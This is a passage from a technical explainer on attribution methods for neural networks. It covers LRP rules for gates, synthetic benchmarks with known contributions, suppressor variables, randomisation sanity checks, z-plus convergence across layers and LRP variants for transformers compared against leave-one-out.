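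The best rule for gates also depends on how the network stores information. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that sending all relevance to the signal worked less well on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the gates then stored some of the numbers. In the same paper, a modified LSTM predicted the final reward of a game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The LSTM's gates registered the moneybag, so sending all relevance to the signal gave this event none, although that rule had worked best at arithmetic. The equal and proportional splits, which had failed at arithmetic, did give it relevance. Someone explaining an unfamiliar LSTM would not know in advance which rule suits it.

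### A synthetic climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a larger task with known contributions. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and gave the points the same correlations as real observations. The value to predict, which stands for a regional climate variable, is a sum of separate functions, one per grid point:

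$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each function C_i is piecewise linear and is zero when the temperature at grid point i is average. Point i therefore contributes exactly C_i(x_i) relative to an average map, however complicated the whole response is.

The methods can give different answers for a single grid point. If its function rises with a slope of 2 until the temperature is 1 degree above average, and then falls with a slope of −1, the true contribution at 1.5 degrees is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The squared sensitivity is 1, and gradient times input is −1.5, which has the wrong sign. LRP-0 also gives the wrong sign if a ReLU network has learned the function exactly. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline gives the correct 1.5, because it integrates the gradient all the way from 0 to 1.5.

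The benchmark's design guarantees the agreement with integrated gradients. In a sum of separate functions, each C_i depends only on its own input, so integrating gradients along the path from the baseline always recovers the true contributions. The Shapley value also recovers them because, without interactions, the order in which the inputs change makes no difference. The benchmark fairly tests whether a method can handle a nonlinear response, but it can't show how a method should divide credit between interacting features.

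Mamalakis and colleagues generated that many maps so that the network would match F as closely as possible, though they acknowledge that some difference always remains. Neighbouring grid points have similar temperatures, so a network could assign part of one point's contribution to the other without losing much accuracy. The group's follow-up for convolutional networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), uses synthetic images of shapes to test whether explanations recover the sign of each contribution. The network classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly, and the group considers such high accuracy necessary for a fair comparison.

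### Known equations of motion

The Lorenz-63 system is a model of convection in a fluid that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Three equations determine how its state changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x) \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The state circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. The system is chaotic, and near the crossing a tiny difference in x or y can change which lobe the state circles next.

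In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a preprint from August 2026, Higgs, Jones and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. They also worked out from the equations, without using the network, how the future state responds to small changes in the present one. Meteorologists call this set of derivatives the tangent-linear model.

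The derivatives are the reference for the gradient. Multiplying them by the current state gives the reference for gradient times input and LRP. Averaging them along a path from a baseline, then multiplying by the distance from the baseline, gives the reference for integrated gradients and the Shapley value. At 500 sampled states, the methods agreed well with their own references and much less with the others. Apart from LRP with z-plus, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. Signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases with the matching reference, but still in 65% to 76% with the others. The signed scores of the gradient were almost uncorrelated with those of gradient times input and LRP.

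Higgs and colleagues therefore conclude that sensitivity shows where the system is unstable, while LRP is better suited to checking which variables the network relies on. In the first equation, for example, neither variable contributes to the rate 10(y − x) at x = y = 0, but the rate's slopes with respect to x and y are still −10 and 10. In the experiment, the gradient was largest near the crossing between the lobes, where gradient times input gave x and y little credit.

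The choice of LRP rule also mattered. LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for z-plus, even though Higgs and colleagues used z-plus in only one layer and LRP-epsilon in the rest. They advise against using z-plus to explain predictions of quantities that can be positive or negative, because it discards opposing influences. They consider it more suitable for outputs that are never negative, such as the strength of a radar echo.

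The reference for LRP is gradient times input, computed with the true derivatives instead of the network's. A low score for z-plus therefore shows that it divides the output differently from gradient times input, but not that its division is wrong. The equations determine the derivatives, but turning those into contributions requires a choice of method.

Most surprisingly, the network's explanations agreed best with the equations near the crossing, where its forecasts were worse, and least in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors don't grow in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there with the wrong derivatives. The gradient is by definition correct for the network, so where it disagrees with the equations, it shows what the network failed to learn. Anyone who took accurate forecasts as proof that the network had learned the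 equations would have wrongly blamed the explanation for the disagreement.

Sensitivities can be checked in a similar way on real weather models, since meteorologists already compute derivatives of their physical models. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In one, by Baño-Medina and colleagues, an AI model and a physical model identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main driver of a cyclone. In the other, by Tian and colleagues, an AI model exaggerated the sensitivity to moisture about tenfold. Contributions have no established physical counterpart.

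### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some inputs carry no information about the answer, but a good model still needs them. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described the resulting problem for linear models of brain recordings. Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + n \qquad x_2 = n \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The model recovers the signal exactly by subtracting the second sensor from the first. With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the inputs are 5 and 3 and the output is 2. The contributions are (5, −3), and the squared sensitivities are (1, 1). Both methods give a nonzero score to x₂, which by itself contains no information about the signal. The contributions also change with the noise. If the noise is −3, they become (−1, 3), although the signal and output are still 2.

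Kindermans and colleagues addressed this problem with two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). The methods split a neuron's input into a signal and a distractor, the part that has no bearing on the neuron's output. They estimate from the data how each input varies with the output y:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_i, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

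These numbers form the neuron's pattern. If signal and noise are independent, the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. PatternNet uses the patterns to estimate the signal in the input. PatternAttribution, which passed the earlier test with shifted inputs, looks for each neuron's root point in the direction of its pattern, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes. For the input (5, 3), the root point is (3, 3), which is pure noise. The contributions are then (2, 0), and they would be the same for any other noise value.

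The z-plus rule also gives (2, 0) if we treat the model as a ReLU neuron, but only because x₂ has a negative weight. Suppose the second sensor records 4 − n instead, so the model has to compute x₁ + x₂ − 4. The inputs are now 5 and 1, the output is still 2, and z-plus divides it into 1.67 and 0.33. PatternAttribution still gives (2, 0), because the second sensor remains independent of the signal.

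Defenders of ordinary decomposition can reply that the model does use x₂. If the second sensor failed and read zero, the output would jump from 2 to 5, which a heatmap of (2, 0) would not indicate. Arras and colleagues similarly argue that LRP and related methods are meant to show the model's own "point of view", not a version cleaned up using other data. By that standard, (5, −3) is the correct heatmap.

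Later work calls an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark around such variables, with 64 input features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) then derived the scores that popular methods give in a similar problem with two features. Several methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score when the features were correlated. Others, including the pattern approach, FIRM and M-plots, gave it exactly zero. FIRM and M-plots examine how the model's average output varies with one feature across the data. In the example, the output equals the signal, and x₂ carries no information about the signal, so the average output is the same for every value of x₂.

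The 2023 paper also argues against using faithfulness measures as a substitute for correctness. A method scores well on a deletion test for crediting x₂, because removing x₂ changes the output. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Attributions of (5, −3) would mislead a neuroscientist who wants to find the part of the brain that produces a signal, while (2, 0) would mislead an engineer who wants to know which sensors the model needs.

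Neither can settle the matter from an LRP heatmap alone, because the contributions would also be (5, −3) if x₂ had nothing to do with the noise and measured something that really counts against the outcome. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the inputs vary together in the data, which LRP doesn't use.

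## Randomisation tests: does the heatmap depend on the trained model?

A heatmap can mark the right object without reflecting anything the network learned. The object in a photograph often has the sharpest edges, so an edge detector, which uses no network, would mark it too. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

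### Randomising the layers from the top

Adebayo and colleagues gave the output layer new random weights and compared the new heatmap with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

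They compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, using the signed scores and then their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by their means, variances and covariance, and HOG, which compares the directions of edges.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which locates important regions using the gradient at the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM hardly changed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code for these two methods that had kept their heatmaps identical when the early layers were random, but confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer.

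Heatmaps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. But when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input or its difference from a baseline, so the picture's outline appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are. Discarding the signs hides most of the change, so it is a poor way to test a decomposition.

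In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. The gradient heatmaps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

They did not test LRP, and mention only that LRP-epsilon is equivalent to gradient times input in certain ReLU networks. The mixed result for gradient times input therefore applies to LRP-0 too, but it is not evidence about z-plus.

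### Why z-plus heatmaps lose the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on several LRP rules, using 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10. On VGG-16, the z-plus heatmaps stayed almost the same (SSIM close to 1) even when some of the convolutional layers were randomised. Z-plus gives every pixel the sign of the output score, so sometimes the whole heatmap changed sign, and they counted such a heatmap as unchanged. The LRP-0 and DeepLIFT heatmaps did change when the weights were randomised.

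The reason lies in how the shares combine across layers. We can write one layer's shares as a matrix in which each column shows how one upper neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below. Propagating relevance through L layers multiplies their matrices:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R^{(L)}$$

Under z-plus, no entry of these matrices is negative. Take a network in which every layer has two neurons and the positive contributions form the matrix

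$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing the columns by 3 turns them into z-plus shares. The table shows the columns of A, A² and A³, the cosine of the angle between them, and the heatmap that results when one upper neuron starts with relevance 1 and the other with 0.

| Layers | Columns of the product | Cosine | Heatmap from first neuron | Heatmap from second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
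| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.80 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 2 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 0.976 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.444, 0.556 |
| 3 | (14, 13), (13, 14) | 0.997 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.481, 0.519 |

After three layers, the two heatmaps are nearly identical. Each column of the new product is a mixture of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the angle between the columns shrinks with every layer.

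In the limit, all the columns point in the same direction c, and the product becomes a matrix of rank one, which can be written as cγᵀ. For any starting relevance v,

$$c\,\gamma^{T} v = (\gamma^{T} v)\, c$$

The factor in brackets is a single number, so the upper layers can change the strength and sign of the heatmap but not its pattern. Scaling the heatmap for display then removes any differences in strength.

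Sixt and colleagues prove this convergence for infinite products of non-negative matrices, provided the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron passes relevance only to a small area of the layer below.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. They started with two random sets of relevances at an upper layer, propagated both downwards and computed the cosine between the results. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. All the other propagation methods they tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although convergence was weaker on VGG-16 for LRP-alpha-beta with α = 5 and β = 4. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 and PatternAttribution both converged. In the six-layer network, the median cosine for z-plus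 was already above 0.999999.

The remaining pattern c still depends on the image and the lower layers. A z-plus heatmap can therefore show what these layers respond to, even if it doesn't show how the upper layers used their responses. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps similarly, as showing which input information the network used in a decision instead of scoring the inputs.

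Guided backpropagation has a different problem, because what makes its pictures clear also makes them less sensitive to the class. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attribute the clarity mainly to the extra ReLU in the backward pass and to the local connections of convolutional networks.

### Two classes with the same heatmap

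In an image classifier, explaining a different class changes only the starting relevance at the top of the network. If the lower layers reduce every starting relevance to the same pattern, the heatmaps for all classes look alike. Sixt and colleagues compared heatmaps for the correct class with those for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

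Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed the problem in the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the pixel rule in the first layer and z-plus above it. The heatmaps for a network's three most likely classes were almost identical, and a heatmap for ten classes drawn at random from its top hundred looked almost the same as those three. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for either class marked both animals.

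Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity of z-plus heatmaps across classes to the pattern of active neurons and the choices made by max pooling, which are the same for every class. But this can't fully explain the similarity, because gradient times input depends on the same pattern and its heatmaps differ between classes. The pattern fixes which neurons receive relevance, but their relative shares can differ between classes, and z-plus evens out those differences.

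Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second heatmap that explains the opposite of the class:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One version computes the second heatmap by spreading the same score evenly over all the other classes. The other version reverses the signs of the last layer's weights. If the two upper neurons in the three-layer example stand for two classes, the difference between their heatmaps is (0.037, −0.037). The contrastive heatmap is then (0.037, 0) for the first class and (0, 0.037) for the second.

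The classes are now easy to tell apart, but the explanation is based on only 3.7% of the relevance, and one more layer would reduce this to 1.2%. The scores also no longer add up to the output. Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction does not resolve the underlying convergence.

When explaining the zebra or the elephant class, contrastive LRP marked only that animal. Gu and colleagues then tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel with average pixel values and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell, where a larger fall is better.

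| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrastive LRP improved on ordinary LRP, though only slightly on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation scored best on VGG-16, even though its heatmaps don't depend on the last layer. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a method can find an important patch without distinguishing between classes. This test therefore can't show whether a heatmap explains why the network predicted one class rather than another. It also uses only one patch per image.

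The same limitation affects much of the evidence for z-plus from deletion tests. But z-plus also did best at finding the target object in the CLEVR-XAI test, where each picture contained several objects. This is probably because z-plus uses the activations, which in that network depend on the question. In an ordinary classifier, the activations are the same whichever class the user asks about.

### Keeping negative contributions

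With negative shares, the columns can keep pointing in different directions. For example, the columns of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) stay at right angles however often we multiply the matrix by itself. But negative shares don't guarantee this, as the results for α = 2, β = 1 show.

DeepLIFT separates positive and negative contributions but lets each turn into the other when passing through a negative weight. Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange. The modified version converged, which is good evidence that the exchange had prevented convergence in the original.

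The composite strategy of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which separated the dog from the cat in their photograph, keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues also tested this strategy on VGG-16. Randomising the weights changed the heatmaps, but mainly in how strongly they marked each area. The pattern within each area stayed the same because convergence began as soon as relevance reached the convolutional layers.

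On ResNet-50, the composites didn't solve the problem. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers where signed relevance can separate the classes, but ResNet-50 has only one. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across the whole image. The composites' success on VGG-16 therefore doesn't show that they will work on newer designs.

### What a similarity score can hide

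Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a bad way to rank explanation methods. When they replaced the regions of ImageNet photographs that each method marked as most relevant with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test favoured the three gradient methods.

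One reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of independent noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is also near zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random heatmap each time would pass easily. Gradients in deep networks are noisy too, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

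The second reason is that random weights at the top don't erase what the lower layers compute. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can make it relevant. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other, and all receive random weights. When the larger activations' total contribution is positive, the smaller activations' total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. So even an accurate heatmap should keep some of its structure.

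Randomising one layer of a network with skip connections may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues did this to a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. The LRP heatmap also stayed much the same, which is correct if most of the signal bypassed the random layer. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all.

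These are strong objections to using the test to rank methods, but they don't justify identical heatmaps for different classes. Comparing two classes changes no weights, and gradient noise can't make two z-plus heatmaps look alike. The lower layers can explain why grass is irrelevant for both classes, but not why an elephant should be positive evidence for "zebra".

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) presents two later versions of the test, intended to repair it. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, instead of comparing two heatmaps for similarity. A heatmap that was already noisy should gain little complexity, so it should no longer score well. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops both versions further.

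Randomisation can also start at the bottom layer, which removes the strongly activated features that top-down randomisation preserves. Binder and colleagues suggest that this order could behave differently, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, includes bottom-up randomisation among the common variants.

In recent tests, the result still depends heavily on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied a variant called SplitLRP to VGG-16 and randomised the last three feed-forward layers. The rank correlation with the original heatmaps was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. Rescaling a heatmap can change SSIM but not rank correlation, so randomising these layers may have changed little besides the heatmap's scale. *Playing the Network Backward* uses rank correlation and HOG but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder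 and colleagues.

The cosine can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one heatmap from an image transformer still had a cosine of 0.963 with the original after the whole network was randomised, but the top 10% of patches in the two heatmaps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Non-negative heatmaps tend to have high cosines. Even two large heatmaps filled with independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Sixt and colleagues' cosines don't have this bias, because their starting relevances included both positive and negative values.

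### When the task hides the difference

The result of the test also depends on the images. In a picture of a single digit, a correct heatmap marks the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar heatmaps from trained and random networks may then be due to the task rather than a fault in the method.

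They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the fine-tuned one, so guided backpropagation passes this test.

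Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example heatmaps, and they didn't test LRP. They also compared whole networks, so differences in the lower layers alone could have changed the heatmaps, and the result doesn't rule out a method that ignores the upper layers. It still shows that a method's heatmaps can depend on some part of the trained network even if the method fails the randomisation test on ordinary photographs. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method that passes may still be uninformative for the task at hand.

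### Stability and information about the class

The z-plus rule converges for the same reason that it is stable. Its shares are non-negative and sum to one, so the total absolute difference between two sets of relevances cannot grow as they pass down through the layers. In the example with the matrix A, each layer reduces this difference to a third. A shift of relevance from one upper neuron to the other therefore soon has a negligible effect on the heatmap, whether it happens because a neuron near the output switches on or because the user asks about another class.

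A rule with negative shares can preserve or even enlarge both kinds of difference. Suppose that, under LRP-0, each of two upper neurons passes 2 times its relevance to one lower neuron and −1 times its relevance to the other, with the larger share going to a different lower neuron in each case. A difference of (1, −1) then becomes (3, −3) after one layer and (27, −27) after three. This keeps the classes apart but also magnifies noise. Sixt and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks, where LRP-alpha-beta avoided convergence when α and β were large enough but produced rather noisy heatmaps.

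This matters more in some applications than in others. Sixt and colleagues suggest that z-plus may be adequate for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence. In a photograph with several objects, a user can check for the problem by computing the heatmap for a second class. If the two heatmaps look the same, neither explains why the network preferred one class to the other.

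## Transformers: new rules, checked by intervention

The rules described so far suit neurons that add up weighted inputs. Transformers also multiply activations together and divide them by their own size, and gradient times input gives the wrong total for both operations. LRP-0 has no specific rule for either, so researchers added new ones. They also changed how they test explanations. They can overwrite an activation inside a language model while it runs, and compare the effect on the output with the relevance LRP gave to that part of the network.

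### Attention and normalisation

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. Every layer has two parts that update these vectors. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how strongly the first token should attend to the second. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

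$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \qquad O = AV$$

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The second part of the layer is a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

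Normalisation keeps the vectors at a similar size throughout the network. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square of the entries.

### Where the older rules break

When a network multiplies two activations, gradient times input assigns them a total of twice the output. For example, if a = 2 and v = 3, the output is 6. The slope is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to v, so a gets 2 × 3 = 6 and v gets 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. With three factors, the total would be three times the output.

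One solution is to treat a as a constant, so that the product is linear in v and v receives all 6. Another is to split the output equally, with 3 for each factor. Researchers faced the same choice with LSTM gates, where the best option depended on what the gates had learned.

Normalisation causes the opposite problem. Doubling every entry of a vector also doubles its root mean square, so the normalised vector stays the same. Moving along the direction of the input therefore has no effect on the output y, which means that

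$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so these scores always add up to zero. For example, the vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 1.4). For the second output, 1.4, gradient times input gives −0.028 to the first entry and 0.028 to the second, so the second entry gets almost none of the output it produced. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call this loss "relevance collapse" in *RelP*. In practice, normalisation adds a small constant to the divisor, so the total differs slightly from zero.

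LRP-0 and gradient times input differ for the smooth activation functions in transformers, as they do for tanh. GELU, a common one, multiplies a neuron's sum z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 1, its output is 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so gradient times input assigns a relevance of 1.08, which is more than the output. At z = −1, the output is −0.16 but gradient times input is +0.08, which has the wrong sign.

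### Holding parts of the network constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed a method that later work calls CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. It treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants. In the example with (1, 7), the divisor stays at 5, so the second output is the second entry divided by 5, and that entry receives the full relevance of 1.4. An attention head with constant weights is a weighted sum of values, so all its relevance goes to the values.

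Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a set of such rules for transformers:

| Part of the network | What the rule holds constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the divisor | the layer becomes linear |
| GELU and similar functions | the factor that multiplies the sum | relevance follows the ratio of output to sum |
| Attention | the attention weights | all relevance goes to the values |
| Product of a gate and a signal | half of the product | each factor receives half |
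| Linear layer | nothing | LRP-0, LRP-epsilon or LRP-gamma applies |

These rules are easy to implement because software libraries can exclude a quantity from differentiation. With LRP-0 in the linear layers, LRP differs from gradient times input only in holding the chosen quantities constant when computing the gradient.

Treating attention weights as constants also restricts what the explanation covers. *Playing the Network Backward* describes its version as explaining the network conditioned on the attention pattern that occurred. If a word affects the answer only by directing a later head's attention to another word, a method with constant attention weights gives it no relevance for doing so.

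Achtibat and colleagues (2024) considered this omission a fault and proposed AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the attention weights. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally, so half of a head's relevance goes to the values and half to the weights. For a head with attention scores zᵢ and weights aᵢ, it passes the weights' relevance back through softmax with the rule

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

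It then splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens have values of 4 and 8, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP gives 3 to the first value and 2 to the second. AttnLRP gives 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the corresponding weights. The softmax step then gives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41 to the first score and 0 to the second.

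The negative sign shows that raising the first score would shift attention from the value of 8 to the value of 4 and so lower the output, which CP-LRP can't show. But the weights had a relevance of 2.5 and the scores receive −0.41 in total, so AttnLRP does not conserve relevance here. Softmax produces positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of the weights doesn't come from the scores. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same softmax rule and describes it as stable but non-conservative.

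### Rules for operations instead of layers

Each new type of network has tended to need its own LRP implementation. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, point out that the software for AttnLRP uses a modified copy of every model it supports. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software libraries already record these operations in a graph to compute gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow it without changing the model.

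The recorded graph doesn't always contain the numbers that LRP needs. LRP uses the values of a and b to divide the relevance of a + b between them, but the library doesn't store these values because the slope of the sum is 1 along both terms whatever they are. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and applies the rules for the operations it passed along the way.

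Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 types of network. The networks included models for speech and for charts, and Mamba, a language model without attention. Their method, DynamicLRP, scored 1.77 in a deletion test on VGG, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation, and the two were equally good on an image transformer. For answers to reading-comprehension questions, they report a top-1 attribution accuracy of 93.70% on RoBERTa-large and 95.06% on Flan-T5-large.

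Wide coverage doesn't guarantee that every rule is sensible. For addition, the paper suggests dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms. Bach and colleagues had rejected this rule because it can never show evidence against the output.

### Comparison with leaving out one token

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with a direct intervention. The leave-one-out score of a token is the drop in the output when the model runs again without that token:

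$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

This needs a separate run for every token, whereas LRP needs only one backward pass.

They first showed that AttnLRP's product rule lacks implementation invariance, using the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If a network computes 2 × 3 first, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12, because the 4 receives half of the total and the 2 and 3 split the rest. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor in both networks, since setting any factor to zero makes the output zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 to each.

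The order of multiplication also affected AttnLRP's explanations of a trained network. You et al. built two versions of a one-layer attention network without softmax, using the same weights but a different order of matrix multiplication. Both classified 85% of small MNIST digits correctly, but their AttnLRP explanations had an average correlation of only 0.79. The explanations' correlation with the leave-one-out intervention was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical explanations for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

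They then explained the sentiment predictions of BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, on single sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its result on a deletion test. The test result is the score for deleting the least relevant tokens first minus the score for deleting the most relevant first, so a larger gap is better. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors.

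| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Both LRP methods did far better than integrated gradients and attention rollout. On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed much more closely with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, but on full reviews the two methods barely differed. The paper's introduction says that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in deletion tests, yet CP-LRP has the larger gap on IMDB.

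Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long texts. On IMDB, both LRP methods had about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out. A long review can express the same opinion many times, so removing one word may barely change the prediction even if the opinion as a whole decides it. The deletion test on IMDB also removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out scored tokens one at a time.

The leave-one-out score also depends on how a token is removed. In the earlier example with two tokens, setting the first value to zero lowers the head's output by 3, which matches the token's CP-LRP score of +3. You et al. instead removed tokens through the attention mask, which makes the model ignore them and gives their attention to the remaining tokens. Masking the first token in the example puts all the attention on the value of 8, so the output rises from 5 to 8 and the leave-one-out score is −3.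 Both scores are correct, but CP-LRP's gives the effect of zeroing the token's value with the attention unchanged, while the leave-one-out score gives the effect of moving its attention to the other token.

The experimenters scaled every explanation so that its scores add up to 1. If the original scores have a negative total, this scaling reverses the sign of every score and of the correlation, which could account for some of the low averages.

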